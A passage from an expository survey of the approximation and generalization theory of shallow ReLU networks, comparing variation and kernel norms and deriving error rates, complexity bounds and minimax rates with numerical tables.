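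The proof relies on estimating integrals from samples. For a function of norm 1, the average over n well-chosen points of the cube differs from the true average by at most C/√n, where C grows no faster than √(log d). The error can be much larger for Lipschitz functions. For any choice of n points, the distance to the nearest one is a function with Lipschitz constant 1 that is zero at every sample point. Its true average is at least of order n^(−1/d), because n balls of much smaller radius cannot fill most of the cube.

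Now suppose that a network of norm δ approximates this distance function to within ε. Its sample average and its true average are then each within ε of those of the distance function, so

c n^(−1/d) ≤ 2ε + Cδ/√n,

where c depends on d. Choosing n of order δ^(2d/(d−2)), with a large enough constant, makes the last term at most half of the left-hand side. What remains is an error ε of at least order δ^(−2/(d−2)).

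This still gives a different function for each δ. To get a single target, E and Wojtowytsch sum infinitely many hard functions with the rapidly shrinking weights 1/2, 1/16, 1/2^27, 1/2^256 and so on. They choose the sign of each new term so that the earlier terms cannot cancel its effect, and the later terms are too small to matter.

The proof works only if the weights shrink this fast, which spreads the hard budgets very far apart. Ignoring constants, the third term gives a bound at a budget of about 2^54 and the fourth at about 2^768. Between these budgets, the error could drop quickly and then level off. E and Wojtowytsch say that a bound for all large budgets would be much stronger. They expect similar behaviour for targets with any fixed number of derivatives, but have not proved it.

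Their exponent 2/(d − 2) is slightly weaker than 2/(d + 1) because the proof uses only the C/√n bound. This bound corresponds to an entropy of about (δ/ε)², and replacing the exponent 2d/(d + 3) with 2 in the three-line derivation above gives exactly δ^(−2/(d−2)). However, the proof also applies to the many other models that satisfy a C/√n bound, including deeper networks with suitably limited weights. A variant of the argument also separates shallow networks from kernel methods.

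### Counting bits instead of weights

Mao and Xu argue that the number of weights is a poor measure of a network's complexity. One of their examples is a formula built from cosines and rounding down, with three adjustable numbers, that can approximate any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 as closely as desired. The digits of the three numbers encode the function, so a closer approximation needs more digits.

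Mao and Xu therefore count the bits needed to store the weights. With b bits, the smallest possible worst-case error for functions with s square-integrable derivatives is of order b^(−s/d). For functions of variation norm 1, it is of order b^(−(d+3)/(2d)), which is the same rate with s = (d + 3)/2. Polynomials with suitably rounded coefficients achieve the first rate up to logarithmic factors, and shallow networks achieve the second. They conclude that the "dimension-free" rate for networks comes from the small size of the target class, not from any special strength of the architecture.

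Sparse grids, a classical numerical method, also have an error bound in which the power of m, the number of terms, does not depend on d. Their error is of order m^(−2)(log m)^(3(d−1)) for functions whose mixed derivatives of up to second order in each coordinate, such as ∂^(2d)f/∂x₁²…∂x_d², are square-integrable. But for a million terms at d = 10, the logarithmic factor is about 10^31, so the bound is useless.

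Mao and Xu go further and say that dimension is not the fundamental limitation. Their claim has merit, because a class with few dimensions can be larger than one with many. Specifying a point on a line of length one million to within 1/4 takes 21 bits, while specifying a point in the ten-dimensional unit cube to within 1/4 in every coordinate takes only 10. For Lipschitz functions, however, the number of bits grows exponentially with d, so counting bits explains the curse of dimensionality better but doesn't weaken it.

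Their claim that no method fundamentally improves on classical approximation orders also needs qualifying, because two classes can have the same entropy but contain different functions. Polynomials approximate very smooth functions well, but single neurons have kinks. For functions of variation norm 1, Siegel and Xu's lower bound for fixed basis functions applies to polynomials, and in high dimension this bound falls much more slowly than the error of networks. Networks do better on this class because their hidden weights are fitted to the target.

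Counting bits also changes the comparison with deep networks. Some constructions reach an error of order p^(−2s/d) with p weights, which beats the classical p^(−s/d). In the construction that Mao and Xu examine, each weight needs so many bits that their bound on the error becomes b^(−2s/(3d)), worse than the entropy limit b^(−s/d), which no network can beat. They suspected that a better construction could need fewer bits. Nagler's networks have bounded weights and reach the entropy limit up to constants for functions with bounded derivatives, so the loss is not inherent to depth.

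### Worst cases and given targets

For the functions made of cones, the counting argument applies to almost every pattern of signs. When the number of cells far exceeds the entropy of the networks, the networks come close to only a tiny fraction of the patterns. But the signs of these cones are random, and most functions that people want to learn presumably have more structure.

A lower bound for a whole class also does not determine how hard any particular member is to approximate. A single neuron, for example, belongs to the same Lipschitz class as the cones but has norm at most 1 in every dimension. The function φ is a specific target that is hard to approximate, but the proof that it exists gives no usable formula. E and Wojtowytsch list as open problems finding a concrete Lipschitz function that networks of small norm approximate poorly and finding general criteria for how well a network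 can approximate a given function. Without such criteria, a better guarantee for a particular target requires knowing more about it than its Lipschitz constant.

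## What changes when the target depends on only a few directions?

It helps to know, for example, that the target varies in only a few directions. A multi-index target depends on the input x only through s numbers, with s smaller than d:

f(x) = F(a₁·x, …, a_s·x).

We can choose the directions a₁, …, a_s to be perpendicular unit vectors. For example, a function of one weighted sum of 99 inputs has d = 99 and s = 1. For multi-index targets, s replaces d in the exponent of Bach's bound, and the title "Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality" is justified in this sense.

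### Placing the weight on the relevant neurons

Write y for the list of s numbers (a₁·x, …, a_s·x). If x lies in the unit ball in d dimensions, y lies in the unit ball in s dimensions. Suppose that F is Lipschitz with constant 1, and approximate it by an infinitely wide network H with s inputs:

H(y) = ∫ max(c·y + b, 0) dμ(c, b).

Each neuron of H is also a neuron with d inputs, because c·y = w·x for w = c₁a₁ + … + c_s a_s. The directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so w is as long as c, and (w, b) still has length 1. Moving each neuron's weight from (c, b) to (w, b) turns H into a network on the original inputs with the same total weight.

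The error bound for s dimensions therefore also applies to a target in d dimensions that depends on only s directions. If the network's norm is at most δ, the error is at most C(s) δ^(−2/(s+1)) log δ, and Yang and Zhou's version removes the logarithm. Neither the exponent nor the constant depends on d.

The argument also works in reverse, because restricting a network with d inputs to points in the relevant subspace turns each neuron into one with s inputs and a weight vector of length at most 1. So f has the same variation norm as F, and 2/(s+1) is the best possible exponent for these targets.

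| Directions s | Growth of δ to halve the error | Growth of m to halve the error | Bounded derivatives that guarantee a finite norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 32 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 7 |
| 99 | 10^15 | 6 × 10^29 | 51 |

For d = 99 and an error of 0.1, a general Lipschitz target needs a budget of about 10^50, ignoring constants, while one that depends on a single direction (s = 1) needs about 10.

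Nothing in this comparison requires knowing the directions. The set of functions with norm at most δ contains good approximations for every choice of a₁, …, a_s at once, so a method that finds the best fit in this set will adapt to the right subspace by itself. (Whether gradient training finds such a fit is a separate question.)

The dimension d can still affect the budget through the scale of the inputs. If each of the d inputs ranges from −1 to 1, then x can have length √d, and shrinking the inputs to fit the unit ball makes the target √d times as steep. The budget for an error of ε then grows to about d^((s+3)/4) ε^(−(s+1)/2), which is a modest power of d when s is small. For s = 1 it is d/ε, which raises the budget in the example above from 10 to about 1,000.

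Sums of multi-index functions also have manageable norms, because the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. Bach applies this to "projection pursuit" models, which are sums of k functions that each depend on one direction. If each function is Lipschitz with constant 1, approximating each with a norm of at most δ/k gives a total error of about k²/δ. With k = 100, a total error of 0.1 requires a δ of about 100,000. Such a target can depend on 100 inputs, and a general Lipschitz target with that many inputs would need a δ above 10^50 for the same error.

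### Why the kernel norm does not adapt

The relevant neurons form a sphere of dimension s inside V, which has dimension d. This sphere has measure zero in V, so a measure concentrated on it lacks the density that the kernel norm requires.

One could instead spread the weight over a thin band around the relevant neurons. For d = 99 and s = 1, these neurons form a circle, and the neurons within an angle h of it make up a share (sin h)^98 of V. At h = 0.1 this share is about 10^(−98). As with the small patch around a single neuron, a total weight of 1 on the band still counts as 1 in the variation norm, but as about 10^49 in the kernel norm.

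There may be cheaper ways to spread the weight, but the formula from the analysis on the sphere accounts for all of them:

γ₂(g)² = Σ ‖g_k‖² / λ_k².

The number λ_k depends on the degree k and the dimension d, but not on how many directions g_k varies in. A degree-k component that varies in only one direction therefore has the same kernel norm as one of the same size that varies in all d directions.

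### A linear function and a single neuron

Two simple functions on the sphere show how large the difference between the norms can be. One is the linear function g(u) = a·u, where a has length 1. It equals max(a·u, 0) − max(−a·u, 0), so its variation norm is at most 2. No representation on the whole sphere has a smaller total absolute weight, because the linear part of max(v·u, 0) is v·u/2. The weighted sum of the unit vectors v must therefore equal 2a, which has length 2, and a weighted sum of unit vectors cannot be longer than the total absolute weight.

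For the kernel norm, try the density p(v) = c a·v. Splitting the neuron into v·u/2 and |v·u|/2, the second part contributes nothing, because a·v changes sign when v does. This leaves

∫ c (a·v) max(v·u, 0) dτ(v) = (c/2) ∫ (a·v)(v·u) dτ(v) = c (a·u) / (2(d + 1)).

The last step holds because the d + 1 squared coordinates of v add up to 1, so each has an average of 1/(d + 1). To represent a·u, we need c = 2(d + 1). The mean square of p is then c²/(d + 1) = 4(d + 1), and the kernel norm is

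γ₂(g) = 2√(d + 1).

Any other density that represents g adds harmonics of odd degree at least 3, which only increase the mean square. At d = 99 the kernel norm is 20, ten times the variation norm. Bach also finds growth of order √d, but his formula gives about 51 at d = 99. His constants are unreliable, partly because he takes the mean square of a·u to be 1 in the proof, when it is 1/(d + 1).

A factor of √d is tolerable. A single neuron g(u) = max(a·u, 0) has variation norm at most 1 but infinite kernel norm, so it is useful to ask how large a function's kernel norm must be for it to approximate g to within ε.

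The neuron corresponds to a measure with all its weight at the point a. Let N_k be the number of independent spherical harmonics of degree k, which grows like k^(d−1). The degree-k part of this measure has mean square N_k, so the degree-k part of the neuron has mean square λ_k² N_k. For even k, this is of order k^(−(d+3)) · k^(d−1) = k^(−4).

Now keep only the degrees up to K. The squared kernel norm is the sum of the N_k, which is of order K^d. The squared error is the sum of k^(−4) over the remaining degrees, which is of order K^(−3). With δ = K^(d/2), the root-mean-square error is

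ε = K^(−3/2) = δ^(−3/d), or equivalently δ = ε^(−d/3).

This is the rate quoted earlier from Bach, who shows in an appendix that no other damping of the high degrees gives a better order. The exponent in the main text of his paper, 4/(d − 2), doesn't match that calculation.

For d = 99, the exact values of λ_k and N_k give the following:

| Highest degree kept | Error relative to the size of the neuron | Kernel norm |
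|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 72 |
| 4 | 9% | 2,100 |
| 6 | 7% | 40,000 |
| 8 | 6% | 570,000 |

A rough approximation needs only a small kernel norm even in 99 dimensions, because a polynomial of degree 2 already approximates most of a neuron's output. Reducing the error by a few more percentage points requires a much larger norm. For a fixed relative error, the kernel norm grows like a power of d, and the power increases as the error gets smaller. The exponential rate ε^(−d/3) applies when d is fixed and ε goes to zero.

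### Lower bounds for fixed kernels

On the sphere, a function with variation norm 1 is no harder to approximate with a bounded kernel norm than a single neuron is. Such a function is a weighted average of neurons and their negatives, and the same weighted average of their approximations has no larger error or kernel norm than the approximation of a single neuron.

In the other direction, E and Wojtowytsch prove a lower bound for mean-square error on the unit cube. N fixed basis functions, chosen to suit the kernel, approximate every function of small kernel norm well. But by Barron's lower bound, any N fixed basis functions approximate some function of variation norm 1 with an error of at least order N^(−1/d). Some function of variation norm 1 is therefore not close to any function of small kernel norm.

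For several kernels based on random features, they conclude that the worst-case error is at least of order δ^(−4/(d−7)). (One line of the paper prints d − 10 instead, but their formula gives d − 7.) At d = 99, halving an error that falls at this rate takes a budget 2^23, or about 8 million, times as large. As with Lipschitz functions, they find a single target that stays hard to approximate at arbitrarily large budgets, and this target has finite variation norm.

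Sharper inputs to the same argument give the exact exponent for ReLU neurons. By the decay of λ_k, every function of kernel norm δ lies within C δ N^(−1/2−3/(2d)) of the span of N low-degree harmonics. And Siegel and Xu improved the lower bound for fixed basis functions to order N^(−3/(2d)). If functions of kernel norm δ approximate every function of variation norm 1 to within ε, then

c N^(−3/(2d)) ≤ ε + C δ N^(−1/2−3/(2d)).

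Choosing N = (2Cδ/c)² makes the last term half of the left-hand side, so the error ε is at least of order δ^(−3/d), the same rate as for the single neuron.

### Lower bounds for random features

*On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) studies approximation by a moderate number of random neurons with freely chosen output weights, which bounds on the kernel norm do not directly rule out. The inputs are standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and the target is a single ReLU neuron, max(w·x + b, 0). The approximation is a weighted sum of r random functions drawn without knowledge of the target. These functions can be neurons, deep networks with random weights or kernel functions, as long as their size is not too large an exponential in d.

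They prove that if the mean squared error is at most 1/50, then with high probability the number of features r times the largest output weight is at least exp(c d)/(200 d⁴) for some constant c > 0. So either the number of features or the size of the weights must be exponential in d. If the features begin with a random linear transformation of the input, as ordinary random neurons do, the bound holds for every direction of w. For arbitrary features, it holds for at least one direction.

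The proof builds a zigzag wave out of about 6d² ReLU neurons that all share one direction. If the direction is random, the wave's mean squared correlation with any function chosen in advance is exponentially small in d. A sum of features with moderate weights is therefore almost uncorrelated with the wave and cannot approximate it. But if the features could accurately approximate every neuron in the wave, they could also approximate the wave, so there must be at least one neuron that they cannot accurately approximate.

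The theorem concerns very precise approximation of a very large neuron. The weight vector w has length d³, and b can be as large as 6d⁴ + 1. At d = 100, w·x is typically about a million in magnitude, so a mean squared error of 1/50 requires accuracy to about one part in seven million. The theorem does not rule out rough approximation like that in the table above.

Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the condition on the size of the output weights is unnecessary. In *Approximate is Good Enough*, Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) strengthen Yehudai and Shamir's lower bound and resolve an open question from their paper. They measure the difficulty of a class of targets by the smallest number of random features that suffices on average, with output weights of any size. Their technique works for squared error, but they point out that an equally strong result for the share of wrong yes-or-no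 answers would settle a long-standing problem in circuit complexity.

Bach notes that if many neurons are drawn at random and frozen, penalising the absolute output weights instead of their squares approaches the variation norm as the number of neurons grows, but that this generally takes exponentially many neurons. For d = 99 and s = 1, a random neuron lies within 0.5 radians (29 degrees) of the relevant circle with a probability of about 10^(−31). In practice, the hidden weights have to move towards the relevant directions to get the benefits of the variation norm.

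### When the inputs share the structure

If kernels adapt so poorly, it is surprising that they come close to neural networks on some image datasets. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, explain this by the distribution of the inputs. The results above assume inputs that vary about equally in all directions. In their model, the target depends on s directions, and the inputs vary r times as much in these directions as in the others. For kernel regression, they find that the role of the dimension d then passes to an effective dimension,

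max(s, d/r²).

With d = 10,000 and s = 10, the effective dimension is 10,000 for r = 1, 100 for r = 10, and 10 once r is above about 32. It falls as r grows because a random neuron depends on the input through w·x. When the relevant directions have a much larger spread than the others, they account for most of the variation in w·x even though w is random, so the network doesn't need to learn these directions.

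They tested this explanation on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 small images of clothing in ten classes. The fine detail in an image contributes little to its variance and probably matters little for its class. On the original images, a trained network with 4,096 hidden neurons, a random-feature model with the same number of parameters and the corresponding kernel methods had similar accuracy. They then added noise to the fine detail of the training and test images, which made the inputs vary more evenly across directions. The kernel and random-feature methods quickly lost accuracy, while the trained network lost much less.

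This supports Ghorbani and colleagues' explanation but is only indirect evidence that the network had found a small set of relevant directions. They call their model highly stylised and expect the structure of real images to be nonlinear.

### When only a few inputs matter

In an important special case, the target depends on only s of the d inputs, and we don't know which ones. The variation norm already adapts to this, since s of the coordinate axes span the relevant subspace. But if every input ranges from −1 to 1, the Euclidean scaling of the neurons again introduces a factor of √d.

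Bach avoids this factor by measuring the hidden weights differently. Instead of scaling (w, b) to length 1, he requires

|w₁| + … + |w_d| + |b| = 1.

This is an ℓ1 constraint, which favours solutions with many weights equal to zero. A neuron's output is now at most 1, however many inputs there are. We can approximate the target by placing the measure on neurons that use only the s relevant inputs. The other inputs have weight zero, so the approximation error is at most C(s) δ^(−2/(s+1)) log δ, which does not depend on d.

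The dimension matters only when we fit the network to data, because with many irrelevant inputs, one is more likely to match the labels by chance. The average product of a single input with random signs over n examples is about 1/√n in size. Across d inputs and the constant term, the largest of these averages is at most about √(2 log(d + 1))/√n. Euclidean scaling replaces the factor √(2 log(d + 1)) with √(d + 1). For a million inputs, this raises the factor from about 5.3 to 1,000.

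The number of input variables can therefore be much larger than the number of examples, and Bach's result holds without any assumption about how those variables are correlated. However, he gives no polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best network.

The ℓ1 constraint is a poor choice when the relevant directions mix many inputs. If w has Euclidean length 1 and is spread evenly over 10,000 inputs, the absolute values of its entries add up to 100, so the neuron's norm can be up to 100 times as large as under the Euclidean scaling. For three inputs, the factor is only √3. The constraint also applies to each neuron separately, so different neurons may use different inputs. Bach suggests that a penalty on groups of weights could lead all the neurons to use the same ones.

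### Structures the norm does not exploit

The variation norm adapts to linear structure, but the curse of dimensionality remains within the relevant subspace. A Lipschitz target that depends on s = 20 directions still needs a budget of about 10^10.5 for an error of 0.1. A target that depends on only a few directions can also have infinite norm, as the pyramid from earlier does both in the plane and as a function of two directions among 100.

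Structure that is simple but nonlinear may not help at all. Ghorbani and colleagues mention images that combine a few wavelets, which are small localised patterns. Different images need different wavelets, so no small subspace contains all the images.

The norm also handles sums much better than compositions. The function |x|² is a sum of d functions of one input each, and its norm on the unit ball is at most of order d. Applying the simple function |t − ¼| to the result gives

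f(x) = | |x|² − ¼ |.

This target depends on x only through the single number |x|². But its variation norm is infinite in every dimension two or higher because, like the cone max(½ − |x|, 0), it has a curved crease along the sphere |x| = ½.

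## How do the rates become bounds on error from finite data?

The approximation bounds assume that the target function is known at every point. A learner has only n examples (x_i, y_i), and the labels y_i are usually noisy. A larger norm budget δ lowers the approximation error but makes this noise easier to fit, so choosing δ requires knowing how easily norm-bounded networks fit noise.

### Fitting random signs

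Toss a fair coin for each of the n inputs, and let σ_i be 1 for heads and −1 for tails. The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions is

R_n = expected value of the largest (1/n) [σ₁ f(x₁) + … + σ_n f(x_n)] over all f in the class.

Rademacher complexity measures how closely the best function in a class can match random labels of 1 and −1. A class with only one function has complexity 0, because the function's products with the random labels average to 0. A class whose functions can produce every pattern of 1s and −1s at the inputs has complexity 1.

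In high dimension, Lipschitz functions fit random signs rather well. If n inputs fill the unit ball evenly, neighbours are about n^(−1/d) apart. A Lipschitz function can have a cone of roughly that height at every input, pointing up or down to match the sign, so their Rademacher complexity is at least of order n^(−1/d). Bach quotes this as the exact order for d above 2. Ignoring constants, it is about 0.25 for a million examples in dimension 10.

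Rademacher complexity bounds the estimation error through a swapping argument, which uses a hypothetical second set of n examples from the same source. The expected loss J(f) is the expected value of the average loss on this second set, so the gap between J(f) and the training loss Ĵ(f) is the expected difference between the average losses on the two sets. Swapping the i-th examples of the two sets flips the sign of one term in the difference, and the swapped sets are just as likely as the original ones. We can therefore attach a random sign to each term, so the largest gap in either direction is, on average, at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. If the loss changes by at most G times the change in the prediction, the complexity of the losses is at most G times that of the functions. For the absolute error |y − f(x)| and for the logistic loss, G = 1.

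### Why the number of neurons drops out

Write z_i = (x_i, 1) and v = (w, b) again, and let f have norm at most δ. Then f is an integral of neurons against a measure μ of total weight at most δ, and

(1/n) Σ σ_i f(x_i) = ∫ A(v) dμ(v), where A(v) = (1/n) Σ σ_i max(v·z_i, 0).

Here A(v) measures how well a single neuron matches the signs. The integral is at most δ times the largest value of |A(v)|, so a network of any width matches the signs no better than the best single neuron with output weight δ or −δ.

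It remains to bound what one neuron can do. The largest |A(v)| is at most the largest A(v) plus the largest −A(v), since neither of these can be negative: the neuron with v = (0, −1) is zero at every input. By symmetry, the two have the same expected value. We can then replace the ReLU with a linear function, as in Yang and Zhou's bound on the largest approximation error:

expected largest |A(v)| ≤ 2 × expected largest v·(1/n) Σ σ_i z_i = (2/n) × expected length of Σ σ_i z_i.

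The cross terms again cancel on average, and each ‖z_i‖² is at most 2, so the expected length is at most √(2n). The result is

R_n ≤ 2√2 δ/√n.

For δ = 5 and a million examples, this is 0.014, whether d is 2 or 100 and whether the network has ten neurons or ten million. Bach proves a bound of this form in his lecture notes and remarks that the number of parameters is irrelevant.

The bound depends on the activation. For neurons whose output jumps from 0 to 1, the proof step that removes the ReLU fails, and Bach's bound gains a factor of √(d + 1).

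Bach also shows that some best fit within the budget uses at most n neurons, whatever the loss function.

### Choosing the norm budget

Suppose that the best possible predictor f* is Lipschitz with constant 1 and that G = 1. Some function within the budget lies within order δ^(−2/(d+1)) log δ of f* at every input, so its expected loss exceeds that of f* by no more than this. Adding the estimation error bounds the excess loss of the fitted network by a constant times

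δ^(−2/(d+1)) log δ + δ/√n.

The first term falls as δ grows and the second rises. Setting them equal without the logarithm gives δ^((d+3)/(d+1)) = √n, or

δ = n^((d+1)/(2(d+3))).

Both terms are then n^(−1/(d+3)), and with the logarithm the bound is of order n^(−1/(d+3)) log n. Bach states the same rate, but his paper prints a different budget. For a target that depends on s directions, the printed exponent has s + 1 in its denominator where it should have s + 3, so it equals 1/2 for every s. With a budget of √n, the estimation bound δ/√n would stay at 1 however large n is.

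Without constants and logarithms, the corrected formula gives these values:

| Input dimension d | Budget for a million examples | Excess loss for a million examples | Growth of n to halve the excess loss | Examples for an excess loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.03 | 16 | 10^4 |
| 2 | 63 | 0.06 | 32 | 10^5 |
| 10 | 350 | 0.35 | 8,192 | 10^13 |
| 100 | 870 | 0.87 | 10^31 | 10^103 |

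If the target depends on only s directions, s replaces d in this table. For a target in ten dimensions that varies in a single direction, halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples instead of 8,192 times.

### The same method for several kinds of target

Bach compares the bounds for several assumptions about the target. He lets each input variable range over a fixed interval, such as −1 to 1, so the radius of the inputs can grow like √d.

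| Target | Bound on the excess loss | Growth of n to halve it, without logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Any Lipschitz function | n^(−1/(d+3)) log n | 2^(d+3) |
| Affine function w·x + b | √d n^(−1/2) | 4 |
| Sum of k Lipschitz functions of one variable or one direction each | k√d n^(−1/4) log n | 16 |
| Network with k neurons | k√d n^(−1/2) | 4 |
| Lipschitz function of s directions | √d n^(−1/(s+3)) log n | 2^(s+3) |

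The fitting method is the same in every row, and only the budget changes. Affine functions and finite networks have finite norm, so networks within a fixed budget can represent them exactly, and only the estimation error remains. The other targets need a budget that grows with n. The table leaves out constants, which depend on d in the first row and on s in the last.

The factor √d can greatly increase the number of examples needed when the exponent of n is small. For one relevant direction, n must grow like d² to keep the bound √d n^(−1/4) the same. Reducing this bound on the excess loss to 0.1 then takes 10^8 examples at d = 100, compared with 10^4 when the inputs stay in the unit ball. However, the complexity bound in Bach's lecture notes uses the root-mean-square length of the inputs, which can be much smaller than the maximum radius if most inputs are short.

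When only s of the d input variables matter, the ℓ1 constraint on the hidden weights replaces n with n/log d in the balance between the two errors. The required number of examples therefore grows only like log d.

Most of these gains disappear if the kernel norm is limited instead. Affine functions keep a rate of n^(−1/2), but for the other targets Bach obtains only the general rate n^(−1/(d+3)), even when those targets vary in a single direction.

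### How close are these rates to the best possible?

General Lipschitz targets can also be learned without a network, by choosing the Lipschitz function with the smallest training loss. This method has no approximation error, and its estimation error has the order of the Rademacher complexity of Lipschitz functions, which is n^(−1/d) for d above 2. Bach mentions results suggesting that this complexity is also a lower bound for any method. At d = 10, halving n^(−1/d) takes 1,024 times as many examples, while halving the network bound takes 8,192 times as many. These bounds therefore give no reason to prefer a network when the target is only Lipschitz.

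Statisticians more often study squared error, the average of (f̂(x) − f*(x))², where f*(x) is now the mean label at x. The minimax rate is the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee over a class of targets. A 1982 theorem shows that for Lipschitz targets under squared error, this rate is n^(−2/(d+2)). The exponent is not directly comparable with those for a Lipschitz loss, because a function that is off by 0.1 everywhere has a squared error of only 0.01.

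The minimax rate also depends on whether the target is assumed to belong to the class. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tsybakov (2013), in *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk*, study classes with metric entropy of order ε^(−p). If the target belongs to the class, the best squared error from n examples is of order n^(−2/(2+p)). If the target can be anything, the error is measured as the excess over the best function in the class. The rate for this excess is the same when p is below 2, but can slow to n^(−1/p) when p is above 2. Lipschitz functions have p = d, so at d = 10 with a million examples, the two rates are 0.1 and 0.25.

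For functions of norm at most 1, the entropy exponent is p = 2d/(d + 3), which is below 2 in every dimension. Substituting it gives

n^(−2/(2+p)) = n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)),

whether or not the target lies within the budget. The exponent is 4/5 at d = 1 and falls towards 1/2 as d grows, so halving the squared error never takes more than four times as many examples.

### Reaching the minimax rate with networks

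Bach's estimation bound works poorly for squared loss. A function of norm δ can take values up to √2 δ, and the squared loss is steep where predictions are far from the labels. The loss's Lipschitz constant G therefore grows in proportion to δ, and the bound on the estimation error scales as δ²/√n. Yang and Zhou avoid this by capping the size of the predictions slightly above that of the target, which cannot increase the error.

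With this change, they first control the estimation error by limiting the number of neurons m. Under squared loss, the estimation error is then of order m/n up to logarithms, and the squared approximation error for a Lipschitz target is of order m^(−2/d). Choosing m = n^(d/(d+2)) balances the two and gives a squared error of order n^(−2/(d+2)), the minimax rate, up to logarithms. At d = 10 with a million examples, this means about 100,000 neurons and a squared error of about 0.1. The norm bound can be arbitrarily large here, because the number of neurons already limits the class.

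Many networks used in practice are over-parameterised, meaning they have more parameters than training examples, and a bound of m/n is useless for them. Yang and Zhou also analyse networks with a norm budget δ and no upper limit on width. Balancing the squared approximation error δ^(−4/(d+1)) against δ/√n gives a rate of n^(−2/(d+5)). At d = 10, halving the error at this rate takes about 180 times as many examples, compared with 64 times at the minimax rate.

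The loss of speed comes from the proof. The bound δ/√n covers every function within the budget, including functions so far from the target that no sensible fit would choose them. Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, count only the functions that could compete with the best fit. They show that functions with norm at most δ and root-mean-square size at most r on the training inputs have a complexity of order

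r^(3/(d+3)) δ^(d/(d+3)) / √n,

up to a logarithm. At r = δ, this is the old bound δ/√n. The exponents are those that metric entropy predicts: adding up the square root of (δ/ε)^(2d/(d+3)) over all scales ε below r gives r^(3/(d+3)) δ^(d/(d+3)), apart from a constant.

The difference between the fitted network and the best approximation within the budget is such a function. Its size r settles where r² equals the complexity at r, because a larger difference would raise the training loss by more than fitting the noise could lower it. Solving for r² gives an estimation error of

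δ^(2d/(2d+3)) n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)).

For targets of norm at most 1, a constant norm bound δ gives the minimax rate derived from entropy above. For Lipschitz targets, balancing the estimation error against the squared approximation error, δ^(−4/(d+1)), gives δ = n^((d+1)/(2d+4)) and a squared error of n^(−2/(d+2)), which is also minimax up to a logarithmic factor. For smoothness β below (d + 3)/2, the same steps give a squared error of n^(−2β/(d+2β)). At d = 10 and β = 3, halving the squared error takes about 6 times as many examples. The width must exceed a minimum but has no upper limit.

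Counting only nearby functions helps less as d grows. Shrinking r from δ to δ/1000 reduces the complexity by a factor of 5 at d = 10 but only 1.2 at d = 100. For targets of bounded norm at d = 100, halving the squared error takes 3.9 times as many examples at the sharp rate and 4 times at the rate n^(−1/2). As with approximation, the sharp rate has unspecified constants, so the simpler n^(−1/2) bound may be more informative in high dimension.

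Yang and Zhou prove the same rates with a penalty on the norm instead of a strict limit. Weight decay amounts to such a penalty. For a neuron with output weight η and hidden weights v, the product |η|‖v‖ is at most (η² + ‖v‖²)/2, and rescaling the neuron can make the two sides equal. At the minimum, penalising squared weights is therefore the same as penalising the sum of the products |η|‖v‖.

A penalty sets no explicit limit on the norm of the fitted network. If the labels are at most B in absolute value, comparing the network with the zero function shows only that its norm is at most B²/λ, where λ is the penalty strength. For Lipschitz targets at d = 10 with a million examples and B = 1, this bound is about 5,600, ten times the norm limit required for the optimal rate. Yang and Zhou close this gap with an inequality that bounds the training error and the norm together.

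### Networks and linear methods

Networks reach the minimax rate for targets of bounded norm, but kernel methods do not. In *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, Parhi and Nowak consider targets whose total bending is at most a constant, with Gaussian noise in the labels. They prove that a network that minimizes the sum of squared training errors plus a weight decay penalty reaches a squared error of n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), up to logarithmic factors, and that no method has a better rate.

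A linear method predicts with a weighted sum of the labels, where the weights depend on the inputs but not on the labels. Kernel regression and smoothing splines with a fixed penalty are examples. For inputs spread uniformly over the ball, no linear method can guarantee a squared error of smaller order than n^(−3/(d+3)).

| Input dimension d | Growth of n to halve the squared error, network | Growth of n to halve the squared error, linear method at best |
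|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 20 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 2 × 10^10 |

The earlier lower bounds for kernels concerned approximation under a limited kernel norm. This bound applies to every linear method, whatever the kernel and penalty, because the labels cannot affect the directions in which the method resolves fine detail.

Parhi and Nowak illustrate the difference with two functions on the plane. The first is a zigzag wave that varies in only one direction. A thin-plate spline, which is a linear method, recovers it poorly from noisy samples, while a network trained with weight decay recovers it well. The second is a smooth sum of three Gaussian bumps, which both methods recover well. Parhi and Nowak adjusted the penalties by hand and compared the fits by eye, so the example shows the effect but does not measure a rate.

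### What the bounds assume

The swapping argument requires examples that are independent and come from the same distribution as the future inputs. Successive frames of a video are not independent, so a million frames may carry far less information than a million independent examples. If the distribution changes after training, the bounds do not apply to the error on the new distribution. The noise must also be bounded or have thin tails, as Gaussian noise does.

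The right budget δ depends on how smooth the target is and how many relevant directions it has, though a learner doesn't need to know which directions they are. With a million examples and ignoring constants, Bach's balance gives a budget of 32 for a Lipschitz function of one direction and 350 for a Lipschitz function of ten directions. Using 350 for the simpler target raises the bound on its estimation error from 0.03 to 0.35. In practice, one can fit networks with several budgets and compare them on held-out examples.

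All these results also assume that training finds the smallest training loss within the budget, or the smallest penalised loss. Bach's bound allows an optimisation error as large as the estimation error. For a smooth loss, the method that adds one neuron at a time reaches that accuracy in about δ√n steps. With a million examples and one relevant direction, that is about 32,000 steps, each of which requires solving an NP-hard problem. Gradient descent avoids solving these problems, but in general it is not guaranteed to reach the minimum.

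## Does gradient training find networks with a small norm?

Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. It usually doesn't limit the norm, so the bounds on estimation error apply only if something in the training keeps the norm small. Researchers can prove that this happens in some settings and that it doesn't in others.

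### Weight decay as a norm penalty

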